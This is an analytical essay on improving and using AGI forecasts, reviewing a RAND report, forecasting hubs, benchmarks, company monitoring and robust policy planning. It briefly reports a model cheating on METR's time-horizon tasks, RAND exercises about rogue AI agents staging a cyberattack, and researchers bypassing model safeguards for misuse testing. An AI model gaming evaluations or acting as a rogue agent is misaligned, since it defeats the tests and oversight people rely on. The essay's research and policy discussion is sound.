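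There is some evidence that outside review helps. For example, titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* models contributed to corrections that moved the models' median date by more than two years. The AI Futures Model would be more useful to review than Biological Anchors, which seems a poor place to start because few people still rely on its dates.

Climate science offers a way to organise such a comparison. Since the 1990s, climate-modelling groups have run the same set of experiments and published the results in a common format. AI forecasting groups could run their models with the same growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, then compare the dates they produce for the same milestone. Any differences would come from the models' structure. In a second round, each group would use its own inputs.

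Funders could use the results to decide what to measure next. In the simple effective-compute model, closing a millionfold gap takes 5.8 years at Epoch AI's growth rates and 5.4 at METR's, so settling that disagreement would move the date by only about five months. A thousandfold disagreement about the computing power that AGI requires moves the date by almost three years. Funding research on the requirement would therefore be more useful, unless computing power stops growing, in which case the efficiency estimate matters a lot.

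But comparing models doesn't necessarily make their answers agree. In 1979 an American scientific committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013, after decades of work on the models. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, largely because researchers had combined evidence from past climates and observed warming.

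AI modellers have less to work with than climate modellers, who can build on known physics and check their models against a long record of temperatures. There is hardly any history of AI automating research. A comparison of AI models could also give false reassurance if the groups borrow from each other, as Thomas Kwa did when he based his model's structure on the AI Futures Model. Still, a few researchers could produce a first comparison within months, and it would show which disagreements justify collecting new data.

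### What forecasting hubs have achieved

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events. Sarma and colleagues report that tracking forecasters' accuracy identified people and methods that substantially outperformed baselines. They want frequent tournaments on AI, with more weight given to the predictions of forecasters who do well. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute already ask many suitable questions, so new money would mostly pay for more questions, consistent wording and systematic scoring.

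Public health agencies have built something similar and measured the results. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that in the early 2010s, American flu modellers forecast different quantities, scored themselves in different ways and mostly published months or years late. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a shared contest for the 2013–14 flu season. The CDC and a university laboratory opened a similar hub for COVID-19 by early April 2020, within weeks of the first forecasts. The hub collected forecasts from more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

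Each week the hub combined the forecasts into one. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the forecasts of deaths against a baseline that carried forward the latest week's number. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) did the same for cases. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers hospital admissions for flu.

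| Forecasts one to four weeks ahead | Models that beat the baseline | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 27 | Most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline |
| COVID-19 cases by state, 2020–21 | 7 of 22 | Beat the baseline, but was unreliable in surges |
| Flu admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | Second most accurate |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | Fifth most accurate |

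Many expert teams did worse than a very simple rule, which nobody would have known without a shared baseline. The combined forecast of deaths was only about 3% more accurate than the best single model, but nobody could tell in advance which model that would be. The combined forecast's advantage was its reliability. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts.

The forecasts were worst when trends changed. Forecasts of deaths were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when they were falling. Case forecasts could have given earlier warning, because cases rise before deaths, but they were less reliable. As three large waves grew, fewer than half of the actual case numbers fell inside ranges that should have held 95% of them. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. An AI hub might likewise do well while progress is steady and fail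 when it suddenly accelerates, which is when a government would need the hub most.

Accuracy also fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Cramer and colleagues found that error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast every state 20 weeks ahead, error at 20 weeks was about three to four times as large as at one week.

AI forecasters would have far fewer results to learn from than COVID-19 forecasters had. The COVID-19 hub could score a forecasting model every week in each of 50 states, while AI companies release only a few leading AI models a month. Correlated outcomes reduce the information further, but less so in a tournament that also covers chip supply, hiring, revenue and new laws. If this wider coverage reduced the average correlation from 0.1 to 0.02, 85 questions would provide as much information as about 32 independent ones, instead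 of 9. Wider coverage would therefore help more than extra questions about test scores.

It is also unclear how much weight to give a good record. The CDC has several seasons of comparable flu forecasts from about 30 teams. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used them to test combinations based on past performance. AI forecasting has no such record. Sarma and colleagues hope to apply performance-based weights to long-range forecasts, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out how. This may not work, because the 2022 persuasion tournament found almost no relationship between short-range accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100. A tournament would mainly show whose forecasts to trust for the next year or two.

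AI forecasters could make tournaments cheaper. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in one 2025 tournament, the five best bots with supporting software scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without it. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software added roughly as much as nine months of model progress. Bots could also answer the thousands of conditional questions needed to find out which events would change people's minds, provided they didn't simply copy human forecasts.

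### Tests that stay useful

Tournaments, trend lines and models all use test scores, so better tests would improve several kinds of forecast at once. Sarma and colleagues argue for lasting institutions that keep making new tests, because any fixed test will eventually stop being useful. Their examples include LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems to avoid ones that models saw in training, and FrontierMath, whose problems were expected to resist saturation for much longer. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated six months after Sarma and colleagues' report came out. This supports their argument that new tests will keep being needed, but makes FrontierMath a weaker example of a durable test.

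New problems reduce the risk that models have seen the answers, but a rise in scores may then only mean that the new problems are easier. Reusing private problems allows comparisons over time until models can solve nearly all of them. A testing organisation could do both by adding new problems each round while keeping some of the old private ones. If the same model solved 50% of the old problems and 40% of the new ones, the testers would know that the new set was harder and could adjust the scale.

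Tests with long tasks are the most expensive to replace, because someone has to find out how long people take to complete them. METR had to estimate most of these times in its earlier suite. Timing three professionals on each of 30 month-long tasks would take 14,400 hours, or about seven working years. At $100 an hour, this would cost roughly $1.4 million, not counting failed attempts or the work of writing and grading the tasks. A government or a large foundation could afford that. It would reduce the uncertainty about long time horizons, and the first results could arrive within a year.

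Tests of AI alone don't show how much AI helps people, so researchers also need randomised trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. They document solutions including standard task libraries and testing infrastructure with recorded versions. Ready-made tasks should let researchers start sooner, which is important because a year-long trial can end up measuring an obsolete model.

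METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes already do some of this work. Sarma and colleagues want governments and foundations to support it steadily instead of through one-off grants. Their list of organisations that need more resources also includes RAND, which is a reason to award the money through open competition, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong. Money alone wouldn't give testers access to models before release, which companies can refuse or grant too late for a thorough test.

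### Records that nobody can recreate later

Economic evidence would arrive more slowly, because firms need time to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues want models of AI's spread that include regulation, company organisation and infrastructure. They suggest that the AI Workforce Research Hub, established under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, could run the work, drawing on usage data from AI companies. Such models would mainly reduce uncertainty about how long an AI capability takes to affect jobs and productivity.

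Collecting useful data takes years, which is a reason to start soon. In 2029, nobody will be able to record how a hospital divided its work in 2026. A survey that follows the same firms from now on would still be useful even if today's economic models turned out to be wrong. Investing in the models is riskier because estimates based on chatbots may not apply to AI that can do a whole job.

At the Brookings event in April 2026, Ray Perrault of the AI Index said he had long wanted data collected the same way every year and in every country. Some topics in the index still have only one data point. Even public spending on research is hard to compare across countries, because American grants mostly pay graduate students, while European researchers are paid year-round and use grants differently. He would rather count the people in each country who can develop AI, but no uniform count exists.

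Some existing sources of data are also disappearing. Sha Sajadieh said at the same event that companies had released more than 80% of their notable models without training code. The developers of several of the largest systems no longer report how many adjustable values their models have or how much training data they used. Without new sources, forecasters may know less about the next generation of models than they did about the last.

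### Monitoring leading indicators

Monitoring could improve the evidence fastest, because AI companies already have much of the data. Sarma and colleagues want them to track how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much code agents write, how often they make mistakes, and which research problems people give them. Companies could keep the figures private at first but record them in a standard format, so they could share them quickly with regulators if governments later agreed on a way to do so.

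These figures bear on how much AI speeds up its own development, one of the largest uncertainties in forecasts of rapid progress. Participants in a 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, broadly agreed that leading companies already used AI to accelerate their research, but disagreed sharply about how far this could go. Better records could show whether the effect is growing, but not in advance where it will stop.

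Sarma and colleagues compare monitoring on short timelines to quantitative finance, with many statistical models using frequently updated data and human analysts adjusting the results. The comparison is useful, but a system that watches many indicators will also produce many false alarms. Suppose it tracks 20, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

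$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Requiring three alarms at once reduces this to about 8%. But waiting for the third alarm takes time, and late warnings did much more damage than false ones in the earlier example. Halving the false-alarm rate there adds only 0.5 to the system's value, while receiving half of the correct warnings too late reduces it by 3.2. When preparations cost little compared with the loss, it may be better to investigate after a single alarm.

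Companies may refuse to share the figures, or change what they count once the numbers start to influence regulators. For example, a company could make its agents look less important by classifying their experiments as routine tests. Standard definitions and occasional outside audits would make this harder, but would also slow the system down.

### Policies that produce evidence

Governments can also design policies to produce evidence. One option is to legally protect outside researchers who test AI models in good faith. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers have to bypass its safeguards, which many developers' terms of service forbid. Researchers who do so risk losing their accounts or being sued. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, similar to the protections American law gives some cybersecurity research.

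Companies could change their terms almost immediately, so this would be one of the fastest improvements. It would help outsiders find abilities that a developer's own tests had missed. However, it would apply only to models that outsiders can use, so they would get no warning about a more capable model inside a company.

When a government requires or encourages testing before release, it could also ask for disclosure of who paid for the test, how long the testers had, what access they received and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. Without this information, a forecaster can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a hurried test.

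A national database of AI incidents would add evidence about harm outside the laboratory, but it would need clear rules about who must report and what counts as an incident. Otherwise, a rise in reports could simply mean that more companies were reporting. Government agencies could learn more from introducing AI into their own offices if they did it in random order. A 2019 American law already requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence, so they wouldn't need a new system to begin.

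### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

All of this assumes that someone will use the evidence. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that they mostly won't. Its author was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, and estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author sees few decisions that this spending demonstrably improved, whereas other causes the movement supports have saved lives from malaria or freed hens from cages.

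The essay also claims that if forecasts were useful, most funding would go to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions. Instead, donors have mostly paid for platforms and tools. The essay suggests they continue to do so because forecasting is fun and has become part of their culture.

The essay claimed that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, had received millions in grants. A member of the centre replied that it hadn't, and that it earned most of its income from organisations that wanted help with decisions. The author accepted the correction. The centre's income is some evidence that customers will pay for forecasts, although the member agreed that platforms and research had received too much money.

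In a longer reply, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. Funders may have seen the details, but other readers can't judge them. In the clearest public example, forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, to fund better AI tests. The forecasts suggested that AI systems would soon score near the maximum on existing tests, and that progress on those tests wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's impact.

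The chief executive also argued that it is fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are hard to trace, and conceded that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI capabilities had been less accurate than hoped. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent, since think tanks may also have little effect. The critic has the better case about general-purpose platforms, but the argument is weaker against tests and monitoring, which give officials direct information about current AI systems that they can use without trusting a forecast.

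A small chance of influencing a big decision could still justify the cost. If the amounts in the earlier example are billions of dollars, the warning system is worth $4.8 billion. Spending $100 million would then break even if it had about a 2% chance of producing such a system and getting a government to act on it. But anyone can justify almost any budget by assuming a large enough loss, a problem that Sarma and colleagues recognise in arguments for precautionary spending. Funders could ask applicants which decision they hope to inform, when it will be made and what result would change it.

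How analysts receive forecasts may also matter. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasting to methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. This seems more likely to affect decisions than publishing forecasts on another public website, though outsiders would find the effect harder to see.

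### What to fund first

Sarma and colleagues defend their full list by arguing that building something unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting something necessary. That may justify the total budget, but it doesn't help a funder choose between a project that takes six months and one that takes three years.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI progress overtakes the work. A six-month project then has an 89% chance of finishing in time, and a three-year project has a 51% chance. The slower project is better only if its results would be at least 1.7 times as valuable. If the yearly chance is 50%, its results would have to be almost six times as valuable. Slow projects are therefore reasonable investments unless the funder is confident in the shortest timelines.

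The table lists the investments in rough order of priority. The times are estimates for a project that starts with money and willing participants.

| Investment | First useful results | Value if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside AI companies | Weeks to months | High, because it could reveal an acceleration before new models come out |
| Comparison of forecasting models | Three to six months | Moderate, at very low cost |
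| Refreshed and private tests | Six months to a year | High, because most other forecasts use test scores |
| Milestone tournaments | Six months to two years | Moderate for the next few years, low for AGI dates |
| Surveys that follow firms, and economic models | Two years or more | High for labour policy, low for AGI dates |

Monitoring comes first because it is fast and concerns the most urgent uncertainty, but funders can't pay for much of it without the companies' consent. Independent tests should probably receive the largest share of the budget. They need far more paid work than a model comparison does, and testers can start on publicly released models without anyone's permission.

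A tournament could start alongside the tests at little extra cost, since the test results would settle many of its questions. The survey of firms ranks last for speed, but funders shouldn't wait for the other projects to finish before starting it, because each year of delay loses a year of records. A small survey now would be more useful than a large one that begins after most firms have changed how they work.

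## How should decisionmakers use forecasts that cannot yet be validated?

Better evidence will take months or years to collect, and governments will have to make some decisions about AI before it arrives. For those decisions, they will need to judge how much weight to give existing forecasts.

### What RAND's ratings mean

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals that people use to judge how soon AGI will come.

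| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI needs computing power but may need other things too |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| The shift towards earlier AGI dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
| Specific AGI dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
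| Economic forecasts | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

According to a note, a "high" rating means that a signal is highly consistent and independent, not that it accurately predicts a date. If computing power grew for another ten years without producing AGI, its rating would still have been correct.

Investment doesn't clearly deserve a "high" rating even by that standard. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other. A company that fears ruin if a rival builds AGI first might also spend heavily even if it gave AGI only a 10% chance. Investment is good evidence of how much computing power companies will have in two years, but weaker evidence of what they will achieve with it.

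Counting the shift towards earlier dates separately from the dates themselves is also odd. If forecasters' current dates already reflect the news behind the shift, a planner who adjusts further because of the shift counts that news twice. Planners have reason to give the shift extra weight only if forecasters react too slowly to news.

### Do independent methods agree?

Sarma and colleagues give the shift a high rating because several "independent" methods show it. Whether the methods are independent greatly affects how much their agreement should count. Suppose a planner starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, and three methods each supply evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The chance rises to 87% if the methods are independent, but only to 43% if all three rely on the same evidence.

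The methods overlap. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus volunteers and modelers all react to the same new AI systems and test scores. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons in its model, and Thomas Kwa based his own model on the project's. Sarma and colleagues cite Negele and colleagues as independent support but describe them as "reviewing the same evidence", so the assessment by Negele and colleagues adds an opinion about that evidence but no new evidence.

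The AI Impacts survey and the compute-based models are probably the most independent of each other, since most of the researchers surveyed have presumably never studied the models. Both now give earlier dates than they used to, but the dates themselves are far apart. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047 in the 2023 wave that Sarma and colleagues cite and 2042 in the next wave, while several models put the automation of AI research in the early 2030s or sooner. Because these are forecasts of different events, they agree at best that the dates are moving earlier.

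Recent changes in forecasts make even their direction less clear. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2025), the Metaculus date for AGI moved from March 2030 to November 2032 between February and late April 2025. On the prediction site Manifold, the estimated chance that AI would break the trend in American growth, unemployment or productivity fell from 52% to 25% in about four months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. These differences suggest that forecasters aren't simply copying one another, but they also mean that the agreement RAND reported between methods holds better for the past five years than for the past two.

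How much it matters whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 depends on what a decisionmaker is planning, although Sarma and colleagues say that the difference has limited operational consequence. A government that began a two-year project in early 2026 would finish it well before 2030 but not before 2027.

### Should governments use probabilities of catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, want governments to ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and that these estimates can't provide one.

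A forecaster could justify an estimate with past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. A tested theory could also justify an estimate. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can extrapolate from the sizes and frequency of the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, which leaves forecasters with only personal judgment. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

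A good track record might make someone's judgment more credible, but arguably not for rare events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate every rare risk without it showing in their score.

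This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose someone instead tested the second forecaster only on events with a true chance of one in a million. The forecaster would say 1% each time, so about three of 300 events should happen. If the forecaster were right, the chance that none of them would happen is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

A few hundred independent questions could therefore expose the exaggeration, but they would have to be about other rare events, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to forecasting AI.

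A decision about whether to reduce a risk implies an estimate of that risk, even if nobody states one. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion to eliminate the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If it declines because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk is below 1%. If the measure would only halve the risk, the threshold is 2%. One reader commented under the essay that nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work, because companies have to make AI controllable in order to sell it. A probability of catastrophe alone therefore doesn't show how much a policy would change it.

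Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that those who want to restrict others have a greater burden to justify their estimates than those who would leave things alone. Better forecasting can't refute this, because it is a view about legitimate government. But the victims of an AI disaster wouldn't have agreed to the risk either, so it isn't obvious that only one side has to justify itself. Another reader objects that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also an estimate with no track record.

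An official would learn more from a range with an explanation, such as "experts mostly say between 0.25% and 12%, with no past cases to go on", than from a single number or the word "serious". The essay suggests that officials would do better without the numbers. It mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which the essay considers extremely high. Words can be even less clear. At a conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that experts' phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

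Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They also support policies that would help even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible. RAND's advice is similar. The practical dispute is mostly about costly restrictions, which make sense only if the risk is fairly high.

### A plan for several dates

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

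Sarma and colleagues write that a government that prepares too little may face dangerous AI without safeguards and have to regulate in a rush. They add that preparing too much may burden start-ups more than large companies, obstruct open models and discourage useful research. The harms of preparing too much are easier to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made.

Robust decision making is a method for making choices under this kind of uncertainty. Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers set it out in the early 2000s, mainly for long-term policy. Analysts start with possible plans instead of a best forecast. They test each plan against many different futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. They consider how likely those conditions are only after these steps. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even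 if another plan would do better in some.

Consider a government that may need to support millions of office workers who lose their jobs to AI. It could build a full system of payments and retraining now for $20 billion and maintain it for $2 billion a year. If it waits until the job losses begin, it still has to build the system, and workers suffer $60 billion of harm in the meantime. Its third option is to spend $4 billion now on a small core, such as the legal powers and a payment system, maintain it for $0.4 billion a year, and spend the other $16 billion when there is a clear warning. Suppose this reduces the harm to $15 billion. The table shows total costs from 2026, in billions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

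| Plan | Job losses begin in 2029 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Build the full system now | 26 | 40 | 68 |
| Build a small core and expand it later | 36 | 39 | 45 |

Analysts often compare plans by regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the best plan for the future that happens. The small core's largest regret is $10 billion, which occurs if the losses begin in 2029, compared with $23 billion for the full system and $54 billion for waiting. If the losses could begin only in 2029 or 2050, the full system would be a better choice than the small core only if 2029 had at least a 70% chance. The government can therefore choose between them by judging whether losses on this scale by 2029 are that likely, without estimating an exact probability. The surveys and expert panels put the chance far below 70%.

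The result depends on which futures the analysts include. If AI progress stalled and the job losses never came, waiting would cost nothing, whereas the small core would have cost about $14 billion by 2050 and the full system $68 billion. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that AI investment and progress continue, and say they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation. A planner who relied only on their scenarios would probably overestimate the value of preparing early.

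The investments they list as useful on any timeline include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting with two members of Congress about similar "no-regrets" actions on AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win a race.

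"No regrets" overstates the case for most of these actions. Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest timelines, many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time. They also want support for AI research, infrastructure and training to continue whatever people believe about timelines, because stopping and starting is expensive. But a programme that trains researchers for ten years would be worth much less if AI could do their work five years from now, so it should pass the same test as any other plan.

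### Forecasts that depend on a decision

An official choosing between policies needs to know what would happen under each. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend more conditional forecasts, such as estimates of how AI progress would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose a licensing rule halves the risk of an AI accident wherever a government adopts it. Without the rule, the risk is 10% in the one case out of five where conditions are dangerous, and 1% in the rest. Governments adopt the rule in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. The chance of an accident is then 3.5% where governments adopt the rule and 1.5% where they don't.

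An official who saw these two forecasts might conclude that the rule more than doubles the risk, when the rule halves it. The rule looks harmful because governments mostly adopt it when they see danger. Forecasters can avoid this by describing the same current conditions in both questions and asking what would happen if a lottery decided whether the government adopted the rule. They would then have to estimate the effect of the rule itself, which is harder but much more useful.

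### Why triggers often fail

The small core in the earlier example works only if the government notices the warning and acts on it. The government can make this more likely by agreeing in advance on a trigger, an observable event that leads to a particular response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners abandon the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own.

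They are also cautious about "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams, saturated tests that were supposed to last for years and reached enormous numbers of users, but no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance and partly to disputes over what a threshold means once AI reaches it.

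METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a dispute could arise. METR estimated the model's time horizon at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Whether the model had crossed a threshold of 80 hours, or two working weeks, would have depended on that choice.

The weak response to past milestones doesn't show that agreed triggers fail, because nobody had agreed to act when, for example, AI passed a bar exam. A fairer test would need a threshold with a rule for measuring it, someone responsible for it and a planned response. The response could be modest, such as a review within 30 days, after which a named official has to act or publicly explain why not. This leaves room for judgment but makes the event harder to ignore.

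A trigger also has to come early enough. If a response takes time $L$ and the time horizon doubles every $D$, the trigger should be at

$$\frac{\text{the horizon at which the response must be ready}}{2^{L/D}}$$

Suppose a government needs a year to prepare for AI that can do month-long software projects, or 160 hours of work. On METR's slowest published trend, where AI's time horizon doubles every 196 days, the government should start preparing when the horizon reaches 44 hours. If the doubling time is 131 days, it should start at 23 hours, and if it is 89 days, at nine hours. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed nine hours in February 2026. A government that waits to prepare until it has convincing evidence that AI can do month-long projects will be a year late on any of these trends.

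Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would trigger security measures based on what AI can do and economic measures based on observed effects such as job losses, with the laws and budgets for responding already in place.

### What governments have done with forecasts

There is more public evidence of officials discussing AGI forecasts than of officials acting on them. The best-documented examples are RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and wanted direct government support.

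Those advising the president gave different advice depending on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

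The exercises suggest that a forecast date given without a definition of the event could distort a real decision. This evidence is weaker because RAND did not randomly assign the definitions and lead times, so people who already favoured an aggressive response may have preferred definitions that supported it. RAND could test whether the definition changes the response by giving half of the groups a definition limited to office work and the other half a much more demanding one, with everything else the same.

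RAND has run other scenarios too. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Exercises like these can show officials which information or powers they would lack in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. Officials' participation also doesn't mean that they changed any policy as a result.

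Other uses are mostly proposals or statements of intent. Negele and colleagues recommended a report to the European Council, ideally within six months because AGI may be near. RAND (2025) says its forecasting initiative combines crowd predictions to inform policy decisions, which describes an aim rather than a result.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the Harvard conference that forecasters should start with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same audience that success in a disaster means reducing the harm, for example from 100,000 deaths to 4,000. An official with that aim needs to know which preparations would save the most lives across several kinds of disaster, and may not need a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

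### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts can affect how AI develops, because AI companies and governments respond to them. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talented people, which brings AGI closer, while a forecast that it will arrive late can discourage investment or make governments complacent.

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry later used this rate in its planning, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match it. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

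A simple model shows how this could affect forecasts of AGI. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 if nobody published a forecast, and each year by which a published date $f$ is earlier than that brings AGI forward by $k$ years. The arrival date is then

$$2045 - k(2045 - f)$$

If $k$ is 0.4, a forecast of 2035 moves the arrival from 2045 to 2041, so the forecast is wrong by six years instead of ten. If $k$ is 1, every forecast comes true, and a perfect record shows only that people followed the forecast. Nobody has measured $k$ for AGI. It is presumably well below 1, since more funding can't guarantee a discovery by a given date, but investment prompted by early forecasts could explain some of the fast progress that seems to confirm them.

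Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, as when a warning of job losses leads a government to protect the workers, or they can cause a different problem. In Two Moonshots, a report that China was aiming for AGI within a year led some participants to recommend speeding up American development. If China sped up in response, an intelligence forecast of a race could help start one, even if the 12-month date was never realistic. Agencies that publish such dates should therefore state their confidence in the date separately from their confidence that a rival is trying to meet it.

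Published forecasts also influence other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the medians from the 2022 tournament could become an anchor for later participants, especially if organisers reward them for predicting one another's answers. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat a narrowing range of AGI dates as part of the case for taking early arrival seriously, but the narrowing supports that case only if forecasters reached their dates independently. Organisers can check this with little effort by recording each participant's estimate, and which forecasts they have already seen, before showing them anyone else's.
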